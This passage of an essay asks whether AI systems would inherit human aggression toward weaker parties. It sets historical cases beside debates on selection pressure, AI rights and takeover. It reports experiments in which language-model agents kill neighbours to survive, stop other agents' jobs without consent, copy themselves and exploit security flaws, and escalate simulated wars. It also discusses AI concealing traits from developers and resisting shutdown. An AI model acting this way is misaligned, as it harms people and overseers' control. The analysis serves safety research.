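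Small sanctions can be enough when the strong have little to gain. If an overwhelmingly stronger party could win a prize worth 1 while losing only 0.1, it would gain 0.9, so a sanction slightly above 0.9 would stop it. This may be why laws against cruelty are easier to pass for dogs than for chickens, which people farm for money. Most American states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws.

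Enforcers also need a reason to act. Pries (2022), in *Organized violence as a never-ending story?*, quotes the economist Douglass North and colleagues, who think states first limited violence by getting the most powerful people to accept arrangements that reduced what they could gain from violence. Such a bargain makes sense among people who could all fight one another, but it gives them no reason to include anyone who can't fight.

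### The Chatham Islands, 1835

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, share Polynesian ancestors with the Māori. By 1835 the two peoples had probably lived apart for three or four centuries, and they held opposite norms about killing. According to Moriori tradition, an ancestor called Nunuku ended early bloodshed by forbidding it. Men could fight with poles no thicker than a thumb to settle a quarrel, but had to stop when one of them bled.

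In November and December 1835, a ship brought about 900 Māori from the Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama tribes, armed with muskets, to the Chatham Islands. Wars on the mainland had driven them from their homes, and they had heard that the Chathams had plenty of food and people who did not fight. The first passengers arrived weak from the voyage, and the roughly 1,700 Moriori on the islands looked after them.

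When the newcomers began to claim the land, about a thousand Moriori met to discuss their response. Some argued that Nunuku's law no longer suited the circumstances. Two chiefs, Tapata and Torea, replied that it bound them in all circumstances, and the meeting decided to offer peace and a share of the islands. The Māori attacked before they received the offer. They killed between 200 and 300 people and enslaved the rest. Overwork, disease and despair killed many more, and only 101 Moriori were alive in 1862.

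The Moriori are strong evidence against the claim that restraint always applies only within a group. They extended a law made for their own quarrels to armed Māori newcomers, even though they outnumbered them and could have attacked the first arrivals while they were ill. But the law restrained only those who believed in it. A Māori witness later told a court that his people had taken the islands and their inhabitants according to custom. The invaders' norms imposed no penalty for conquest, and no outside power was there to impose one.

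Inherited aggression cannot easily explain why such close relatives behaved so differently. Norms might, but so might the environment, which Jared Diamond emphasises in his account in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). The islands were too cold for Polynesian crops and could support only a small population of foragers, for whom war might have been ruinous. The Māori came from a crowded land of rival farming peoples and were refugees themselves, so cues of threat and scarcity could also help explain their behaviour.

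The colonial government eventually intervened. Moriori elders petitioned the governor, and in 1863 the islands' magistrate proclaimed the slaves free. But in 1870 the Native Land Court gave more than 97 per cent of the land to Ngāti Mutunga, on the ground that they had conquered it.

### The British slave trade

British abolition is the best-known case of a strong party giving up a profitable way of harming outsiders. In the last quarter of the eighteenth century, British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than those of any other country. In 1807 Parliament banned the trade.

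The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition followed the economic decline of the sugar colonies. In the model's terms, he thought abolition resulted from a fall in V and was wrongly credited to moral concern. Seymour Drescher answered in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade and the colonies were still growing when Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. Most historians now accept that the trade was profitable at that time, so a fall in V is unlikely to be the main explanation.

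Public pressure against the British slave trade is a better example of restraint on the strong. In 1792 about 390,000 people, many of them without a vote, signed petitions against the trade, and several hundred thousand gave up West Indian sugar. Very few had anything to gain. But even this campaign used self-interest. In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen helped draft a ban on supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which its supporters presented as a way to hurt France in wartime. The ban ended much of the British trade before Parliament voted on the moral question.

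The sanctions also had to become harsher before they worked. The 1807 Act fined traders £100 for each enslaved person found on board, and some traders treated the fines as a business expense. In 1811 Parliament made slave trading a crime punishable by up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony, and open British participation soon collapsed.

Britain then spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trade. Its navy seized about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign and that it cost Britain, including indirect losses, nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. Their figure for the indirect losses rests on many assumptions, but even much smaller losses would be hard to explain by self-interest. Ships of other nations still carried roughly three million Africans across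 the Atlantic after 1807.

Enslaved people had some power to retaliate. The revolution in Haiti had shown British planters what could happen to them, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery two years later. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano could also describe the slave trade to British readers, which no animal can do. Fear of revolt fits the end of slavery better than the end of the trade, since neither buyers in Jamaica nor captives in West Africa could punish voters in Manchester.

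Abolition therefore shows that a norm can protect outsiders from a much stronger party, even at real expense to that party. But the protection came late. British ships had carried some three million Africans by the time Parliament banned the trade. Britain also looked after its own interests when it ended slavery. Parliament paid £20 million in compensation to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. British officials later cited the suppression of slavery as a reason for taking African territory, including Lagos in 1861.

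### Whales

Whales cannot petition, revolt or trade, so any penalty for killing them has to come from people. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. Many people see the moratorium as proof that humans can restrain themselves for another species' sake.

Schneider and Pearce (2005), in *Did regulation save the whales?*, give most of the credit to economics. The timing supports them, because Britain and the Netherlands had stopped Antarctic whaling in the early 1960s, two decades before the vote. Vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in margarine, and the largest species had become so rare that they were expensive to find. In the model, V had fallen and c had risen before the Commission added a substantial S.

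A low price protects an animal only until somebody finds a new use for it or a cheaper way to kill it. Whales had an earlier, temporary reprieve when American whaling declined in the last three decades of the nineteenth century because the market for oil was weak (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, *Modern Whaling*, 1997). According to GeoGarage (2024), whale products became much cheaper to supply in the twentieth century, and demand returned more strongly than before. Whalers used steam-powered boats, explosive harpoons and factory ships to kill nearly three million whales in that century.

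Changing norms also contributed to the fall in demand. In 1970 the United States listed the large whales as endangered, which closed its market to whale products. It later threatened to expel Japanese boats from American fishing grounds, and Japan withdrew its formal objection to the moratorium. One strong party used the threat of a sanction against another to protect whales, which could not protect themselves. The threat soon lost most of its force because the United States ended Japanese fishing in its waters anyway. Japan began issuing permits to kill whales for research in 1987, and left the Commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling.

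Enforcement was much worse before the moratorium. Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 whales, many from protected species, without reporting them. A rule that relied on each country to count its own catch could not make S large.

Falling demand probably explains most of the decline in whaling up to the 1980s. The norm against whaling may have mattered more afterwards, since whales became cheaper to hunt as they recovered. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic have grown from a few hundred to about 25,000, and hardly anybody hunts them. But weak demand may also be part of the reason. Japanese consumption of whale meat has fallen by about 99 per cent since 1962, and Norwegian whalers, who hunt legally because Norway objected to the moratorium, have recently caught half their quota or less. The norm has therefore not yet been tested with plentiful whales and a lucrative market at the same time.

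*Buying Whales to Save Them*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that present policies are failing and that conservation should combine ethics with economics. One way to do this is to let conservationists buy whaling quotas and leave them unused. Whalers could then earn money by leaving whales alive, but the whales would be protected only as long as someone else was willing to pay.

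### Sharing law with an artificial successor

Some scholars hope that law could also restrain AI systems from harming humans. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the most detailed case in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which proposes giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights, so an AI would not need to be conscious to have them.

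The argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma between humans and an AI whose goals partly conflict with human ones. If each side ignores the other, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a third of what they would have gotten by ignoring each other.

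Salib and Goldstein think present law creates this situation. An AI system is its owner's property, and an owner has reason to switch off or retrain a system that pursues the wrong goals. The system therefore has reason to resist, and the owner has reason to act before it does. Threatening to punish the system doesn't deter it, because it already expects to be switched off or retrained.

They find a right not to be switched off an unreliable remedy. Suppose a successful attack is worth 5,000, and humans exploit the AI but protect it well enough to leave it with 1,500, keeping 3,500 themselves. The AI does better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Now suppose a successful attack is worth only 3,999. Humans would still have to give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000, which is impossible because the two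 shares would total more than 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw a right that gave them nothing in return.

Trade gives both sides a reason to keep cooperating. Humans might trade an AI computing power for a vaccine, with each side gaining 3 units of value. After 1,667 such exchanges, each has gained 5,001 units, slightly more than it could have won by attacking. Courts can enforce these exchanges because each is small, but they could not enforce a mutual promise never to attack, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

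Contracts also make punishment possible, since an AI with property has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein suggest making its rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight and reporting how it uses its computing power. Penalties would have to reflect how much closer a violation brought the AI to being uncontrollable, because the violation might do no immediate harm.

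Whether trade is better than attack depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting later gains for less) and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges required. That is wrong if the gains are constant. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. Trade is better only if the loss per exchange is below 0.06 per cent. This allows a discount of nearly 20 per cent a year for daily exchanges, but only about 0.7 per cent for monthly ones. A small chance that the other side will attack has the same effect as impatience. Gains that grew over time would favour trade, and Salib and Goldstein expect trade to make both sides richer.

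The game also ends when someone attacks, so the winner earns nothing afterwards, but a victorious AI could presumably keep working. If it gained 2 in each later round on its own, trade would need 5,000 rounds to overtake attack, and if it gained 3 or more, trade would never catch up. The result therefore depends on how much humans add to what the AI could do without them.

Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could give an AI a reason to hire people even if it is better than them at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 for it, even though the accountant is slower. An AI might similarly hire people to maintain its servers so that it could use its scarce computer chips for more valuable work. This works if the AI is short of chips, because people do not need advanced chips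 to live. If it is short of energy, which people do need, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to take the power supply and let people die. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage, because the AI may have a much better use for the land that feeds its workers than for their labour.

Salib and Goldstein cite two studies that support the link between trade and peace. One found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. The other was an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is the better evidence because the researchers assigned the shares at random. Neither study involved a party that could have taken everything at little risk.

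A sceptic can object that the strong obey law only while they need it, as realists in international relations say of states, which have no world government above them. Salib and Goldstein reply that judges, police officers and company managers do follow domestic law, and would not start honouring an AI's contracts merely because doing so was wise. They add that even in their best case, peace is only one of two stable outcomes, because each side wants to cooperate if the other will and to attack if the other will. Granting rights early, while AI is still weak enough to exploit, would be a believable sign that humans intend to cooperate, because they would be giving up the chance to exploit it.

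That is a good answer about humans and AI systems of roughly equal power, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it does not cover a superior AI. An AI that could win with little loss and needed nothing from people would have no reason to keep its bargains. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, and they suggest ways to delay it, including a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. These measures raise c. They protect people by preventing AI from becoming superior, but a superior AI could still ignore the law.

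Law might still restrain superior AI systems if there were many of them and they needed it to deal with one another. Salib and Goldstein model AI as a single player, but Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that machines which relied on property law among themselves would be reluctant to rob humans, for fear that nobody's property would be safe afterwards. S would then come from the other machines.

Salib and Goldstein give an example in a footnote that supports Hanson's mechanism but also shows how weak it can be. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants descended from converted Jews. Foreigners who had lent to those merchants could not recover their money and became reluctant to do business in Portugal at all. Hanson would predict this damage to trade, but the seizures continued because the Inquisition kept the assets and the king could do little to stop it. Slave-owning societies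 went further and made some people the property of others, while their courts enforced contracts among the owners for centuries. Owners had no reason to fear for their own property as long as everyone knew who could be owned.

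## What an artificial successor would inherit

Norms and institutions have restrained people, who all inherit roughly the same tendencies. An AI system inherits nothing by descent, so if premise 5 is true of AI, the system must acquire aggression some other way.

If aggressive AI systems spread more than others, selection could favour aggression anew, as it did among chimpanzees, even in systems that had never been trained on accounts of war. An AI system with no competitors could still learn aggression from human writing.

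### Hendrycks's argument from selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, makes the best-known case for selection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
2. Retention: later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
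3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

These conditions don't require genes, so products can meet them. Web browsers varied, and each release resembled the one before. Users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, and rival browsers then copied Chrome's features. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet the conditions too. There will be many kinds, because armies, companies and private users want different things from AI. Developers reuse code, data and designs from earlier systems, and people will copy the systems that work best.

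Competition then determines what "best" means. Suppose a company's AI writes good advertisements for a year. The company stops checking its work, then gives it vaguer goals, a bank account and eventually the power to hire and fire. Nobody in this story wants to hand control to machines, but a rival that insists on human approval for every decision is slower and loses business. Armies face the same pressure from other armies.

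The last step in the argument is that selection under such pressure favours selfish traits. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. The lancet liver fluke is selfish in this sense because it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both, even though the fluke intends no harm. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will do worse whenever undetected crime brings an advantage. An AI that merely seems useful may sell as well as one that is. An AI that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that people can easily remove.

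Hendrycks adds that a few careful developers cannot prevent this, because others will build less scrupulous systems that outcompete theirs. It could also happen quickly, since an AI generation might take minutes rather than the decades a human generation takes.

His conclusion is both broader and weaker than premise 5. By his definition, an AI that takes over somebody's job has often behaved selfishly, even though it has attacked no one. Selection for selfishness would produce aggression only where aggression helped a system spread. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he contrasts Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and whose rules people could inspect, with modern neural networks, whose answers nobody can fully explain. This shows that developers have given up transparency for performance, but a program can be opaque without being hostile.

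Hendrycks supports his claim that selection applies beyond biology with the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes in a population. If copies exactly resemble their originals, the equation reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is how much of the trait a system has, w is how many copies people make of it, and the bars mark averages. Suppose half of all AI systems are ruthless (z = 1) and half are docile (z = 0). If people make three copies of each ruthless system for every two of a docile one, the ruthless share rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one generation and to about 98 per cent in ten. If people prefer docile systems by the same margin, the ruthless share falls to about 2 per cent. Lewontin's conditions are met either way. They establish that the population will change, but the direction depends on who makes the copies and what they want.

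### Breeders with foresight

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this point in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In a typical Darwinian population, small undirected changes pass from parents to offspring. In AI development, by contrast, engineers make large, deliberate changes and copy ideas from rival companies, so lines of descent mix. Above all, people choose which systems to keep, and they can think ahead.

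Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as life in the wild does. But breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, so many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. His premises need only a broad sense that includes breeding, but his conclusion describes what happens when nobody chooses which variants reproduce. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection matters little in biological theory. That is reasonable when asking whether a population evolves, but anyone forecasting AI has to predict what it will evolve into.

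Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems clearly qualified when Boudry and Friederich wrote, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. But a domesticated population can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Someone could therefore make Premise 5 true deliberately, without any blind selection.

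A clever AI might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide whatever they would reject. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish system would do this but find the argument close to circular, because the system must already be selfish to have anything to hide. They add that a Darwinian version of the argument would require each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever responding effectively.

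The charge of circularity holds only if selection has to supply the initial selfishness. Human writing could supply it instead, and selection would then determine whether it spread. Suppose ruthless systems are so profitable that people make 10 per cent more copies of them, but developers detect and discard a fraction d of them in each generation. The ruthless share grows if 1.1 × (1 − d) is greater than 1, so developers have to catch just over 9 per cent of the ruthless systems each time to stop the growth. That isn't a demanding standard, but it becomes harder to meet if the systems that escape are the ones best at concealment, because developers will then build the next generation from those.

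Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour the traits he fears in one scenario, where AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing power. They note that even then selection might not be blind, since intelligent systems might plan their own successors. Whether that is reassuring depends on what those systems would plan for.

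### What a formal model adds

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, had offered verbal arguments instead of a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models. Cowen wanted such a model to include two things. The first was that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Some may want ruthless assistants, but Cowen says he does not hire ruthless employees. The second was that people can give AI systems contracts that reward good results, as employers do with staff whose effort they cannot watch.

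Contracts of this kind help only while people control the reward. An agent that can take the money whether or not it does the work has no reason to care about the terms. Cowen's second suggestion is therefore weakest when the AI is superior, which is the case the argument from an aggressive past is about. His first suggestion is a fair demand, and the model in Ely and Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) partly meets it.

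In their economy, companies own machines whose software divides the output between goods for people and new machines that run the same software. The efficient software builds just enough machines to replace those in use and leaves the rest of the output for people. Small copying errors sometimes produce software that builds slightly more machines. If two versions started out equally common, one that built 1.01 replacements for itself each generation would outnumber one that built exactly one by about 145 to 1 after 500 generations, if nothing held it back.

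If buyers can tell exactly what software a machine runs, the price of the self-promoting machines falls, companies use them less, and they eventually disappear. But if buyers see only an imperfect signal of how each machine performs, they can still detect large deviations, while tiny ones look almost the same as normal variation. Ely and Szentes prove that as the deviation gets smaller, the market's penalty shrinks faster than the reproductive advantage.

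As an invented example, suppose a deviation of size x brings an advantage of x and a penalty of 100x². A deviation of 5 per cent has an advantage of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.25, so it dies out. A deviation of 0.5 per cent has an advantage of 0.005 and a penalty of 0.0025, so it spreads, and another small deviation can then build on it. Unless the signals are perfectly accurate, the model has only one stable outcome, in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

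In answer to Cowen's question, the model includes buyers' preferences, and they do not prevent the disaster. But people in the model can only buy and sell. They cannot pass a law, recall a product or reinstall an earlier version. Software companies keep exact copies of old programs, which dog breeders cannot do with dogs, so they could undo this sort of drift if they noticed it. People losing their food to machine factories would notice long before their consumption reached zero. The machines in the model harm people by displacing them, without any hostility, so the model does not support premise 5.

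### Is AI about to go feral?

The dispute resumed in April 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. Boudry replied in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in Quillette, and at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

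Both sides accept that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one system they discuss, keeps an archive of coding programs, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the result. Müller and his co-authors think such methods are gradually moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because researchers chose the coding tests that determine which programs have descendants. He contrasts it with Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there without anybody selecting for them, though only inside a sealed simulation.

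Müller and his co-authors also object that farmers breed animals for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control them. AI developers select for intelligence, which could close the intelligence gap that makes control possible. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The example shows that skill can grow without a wish to escape. It is weaker evidence about systems that write code and use the internet, because a chess program can only choose moves.

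Hobbyists and competitors can also copy and modify published models, and they may not care about docility. Boudry points out that thousands of farmers bred the old varieties of crops with no central plan, and that breeders who want different things are unlikely to converge on a single selfish type. This is a good argument about the average AI system, but a mostly harmless population could still include one line bred to copy itself and avoid deletion.

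Boudry thinks AI will probably go feral at some point, by accident or through malice. He grants that efforts to eradicate it would favour the most resistant strains, just as antibiotics do with bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. In a footnote he allows one exception, the large animals that human hunters wiped out, but he thinks feral AI would face well-behaved AI systems as well as people. That exception is the closest of his examples to the case in dispute, since the hunters were far more intelligent than their prey. Its relevance depends on whether the well-behaved systems stay as capable as the feral ones.

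In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry said that breeding could go wrong too, because developers judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare catastrophic failures. Even a system that passed 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also selected for behaviour without understanding genetics. That is true, but a dog that turns savage can injure only a few people before somebody stops it.

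Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other computers. These results remove one obstacle to a feral population, but the copies would also need to vary, pass on their differences and survive outside the laboratory for many generations. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce the ability to self-copy. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), complain that nobody has defined the line between breeding and an ecosystem in terms a regulator could measure.

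The two sides disagree less about policy than about timing. Müller and his co-authors want humans to keep complete central control over how AI systems reproduce, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute. Boudry supports a ban on releasing systems that replicate themselves. On present evidence, people still decide which AI systems have successors, so selection is not yet a reason to expect human-like aggression in these systems.

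### Kindness has a history too

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI's lack of violent ancestors should worry the many people who find it comforting, because human kindness also comes from primate history. They make this argument in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares start with someone who winces on seeing another person drop a rock on their toe. Early humans needed to predict one another, partly to tell friends from people about to betray them. Brains are complicated, but each person had a similar brain to use as a template, and could imagine being the other person to see what they would think. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this imagining was never fully separate from a person's own feelings, so imagining pain came to hurt a little, and empathy would then be a side effect of using one's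 own brain to predict others.

An AI cannot use this shortcut in the same way. It has no toes or pain nerves, so it cannot learn what a stubbed toe feels like by imagining stubbing its own. It has to build a model of human pain from the outside, as a doctor might learn the symptoms of a disease she could never catch. Even an extremely accurate model might not make the AI care about that pain.

Yudkowsky and Soares think wider kindness depended on further accidents. Human friendship, romantic love and family feeling merged into a general goodwill that can extend to anyone. A species better at mathematics when it began living in large groups might have evolved exact feelings about kinship, caring about each relative in proportion to shared genes and not at all about strangers. They also think culture mattered, crediting Christian belief in the equality of souls with a large part in ending slavery,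 and are unsure whether people would have ended it without that belief. They would be sad but not shocked to find that only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think such concern is even less likely to appear by itself in an AI.

If they are right, showing that premise 5 is false would not make the weak any safer. Guilt can hold back even an attacker who has nothing to fear from others, but an AI might not feel guilt.

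Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their account of empathy is a guess, and their conclusion is less certain for language models than for a machine built without human data. A model trained to predict what people write has to represent grief, pity and shame, as well as rage. Representing these emotions does not make the model feel them, but developers can reinforce the patterns they prefer. Some people, such as Hanson, hope to pass human culture on to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that culture made people kind by acting on human brains, and would affect a different kind of mind differently. Researchers can partly test this by observing how models trained on human culture treat others.

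### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami placed agents controlled by language models on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each agent had a store of energy and died if it ran out. Standing still used one unit a turn and moving used two. Agents could eat, send messages, share energy, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The instructions described these options without telling the agents to survive.

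In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that did nothing would last about 20 turns, and killing its neighbour immediately would give it roughly 20 more. A second version added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the instructions.

Masumori and Ikegami report percentages without saying how many trials they ran, but their figures make it possible to work this out. Every attack rate is a multiple of one sixth. For Claude Sonnet 4, sharing occurred in 16.7 per cent of trials, with an average of 0.333 shares per trial and a standard deviation of 0.816. Six trials with two shares in one of them and none in the others would give exactly these numbers, whereas twelve trials could not. The other sharing figures that come from a single trial also fit six. The results in numbers of trials are therefore almost certainly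 these:

| Model | Attacks, standard instructions | Attacks, told it was a game | Sharing, standard instructions | Sharing, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
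| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

GPT-4o's fall from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent is a difference of four trials. If the added sentence had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time. The zeros are also uncertain, since a model that never attacked in six trials could have a true attack rate of up to 39 per cent. Some of the differences between models are large enough that they are probably real, but the individual percentages are very imprecise.

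Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's restraint in the game as a sign that its attacks otherwise reflect a real survival instinct. But GPT-4o may have been writing what suited the scene. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that apparent malice in language models mostly arises this way, because a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue it. The instructions in this experiment made such a story easy to write, since they gave agents the option to "attack and kill" others, listed each agent's descendants, and asked it to describe its thoughts and feelings. One agent apologised before it attacked and explained that it needed energy to survive. However, the agents behaved much the same when Masumori and Ikegami tried milder words for attacking in preliminary tests.

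A further experiment is evidence against a single survival drive. Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure beyond a strip of poison, and warned that stepping on the poison would kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed its neighbour in half the scarcity trials, obeyed every time. GPT-4.1-mini, which had never attacked, obeyed in only a third of trials. If one instinct for self-preservation explained both results, the models that killed to stay alive should also have refused to cross the poison. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are not small models, never attacked.

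Knowing whether an attack came from instinct or from storytelling helps predict the next one, even though it makes no difference to the victim. Human hostility to outsiders seems to respond to signs of threat. If Boudry is right, a language model's aggression responds to signs of what kind of text it is in, and a single sentence may start or stop it. That is encouraging because developers control many of those signs, but worrying because users and events control the rest.

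### Wars and animals

Human writing contains a great deal about war and about eating animals, so a model trained on it may inherit attitudes toward both. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models govern eight imaginary countries, choosing actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models they tested tended to escalate conflicts. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback, which suggests that this training had suppressed some of what the other models had learned from text. The models are old, and no real people were at risk in the simulation, but the comparison bears directly on premise 5 because aggression learned from text may not persist if later training can reduce it.

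Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested language models' attitudes to animals. The models could recognise statements that gave animals less moral weight because of their species, but rarely condemned them. They often made excuses for harming farmed animals but refused to make them for other animals. This is close to how people behave, and the models most likely learned it from people.

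When an animal had greater mental abilities than a human, the models tended to favour the animal. This suggests that they weighed ability more heavily than species. A far more capable AI that applied the same rule would place humans roughly where people place chickens. The models were only answering questions, and their answers may be a poor guide to how they would act. Still, the answers are more consistent with the fear that AI has learned how humans justify using weaker minds than with the idea that it has learned to attack them.

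### Current models and a shared budget

Newer models have competed for resources in more ordinary settings. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave between 4 and 16 imaginary researchers an AI agent each. The agents had to run their researchers' jobs overnight on a shared computing budget too small for all the jobs. They could message one another and could stop or shrink other agents' jobs.

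The GPT and Qwen models stopped another agent's job without agreement or warning between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether the other agents had consented, so one of the models being compared helped produce these counts. However, stopping a job leaves a record that is fairly easy to check.

Taking computing time from a colleague looks like a mild form of proactive aggression, though runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work in total than runs of the same scenario without it. Some agents may have been removing unimportant jobs to make room for important ones, as a manager would. Even so, the researchers whose jobs were removed lost computing time without being asked. Models given the same task and the same scarcity behaved differently, which suggests that neither scarcity nor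 human text determines the outcome.

The agents more often failed by being passive. As the groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Groups of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent that served everyone achieved 64 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues improved the results by adding an agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others.

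They also found that agents in a simulated clinic were too deferential. Urgent patients needed appointments on a day that was already full, and the right course was to move a routine appointment. When Opus 5 agents failed to get a patient seen in time, they had most often booked a later day instead. Clear instructions raised their success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. Agents with an inherited drive to dominate would have pushed their own patients forward, but here they were too reluctant to do so.

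Groups of identical agents can also fail without any conflict of interest. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of agents, all copies of one model, had nine jobs to place between two options, one with room for six and the other for two. After the agents all saw the same record of an earlier success, every group unanimously chose the larger option, so each group completed six jobs when eight were possible.

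If one person in a hundred would exploit a helpless stranger, the other ninety-nine may stop them. Copies of a single AI model share the same dispositions, so if the model is disposed to exploit the weak, every copy is, and a situation that triggers this in one may trigger it in thousands at the same moment. All the copies may be safe if the model lacks that disposition. The history of any species is a record of individuals who differed, so it offers little guidance about how a population of copies would behave.

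## Estimating future conduct from the historical record

A record of past conduct predicts only new cases that resemble the old ones, and copies of a single AI model are an extreme case of this problem. Insurers forecast next year's car accidents fairly well without knowing why any particular driver crashed, because drivers, roads and cars change little in a year and because insurers compare each driver with similar people. A forecast from a species' history likewise requires a stable disposition behind the conduct, similar circumstances, and a reference class (the set of past cases the forecast draws on) that fits the new case.

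### Habits and circumstances

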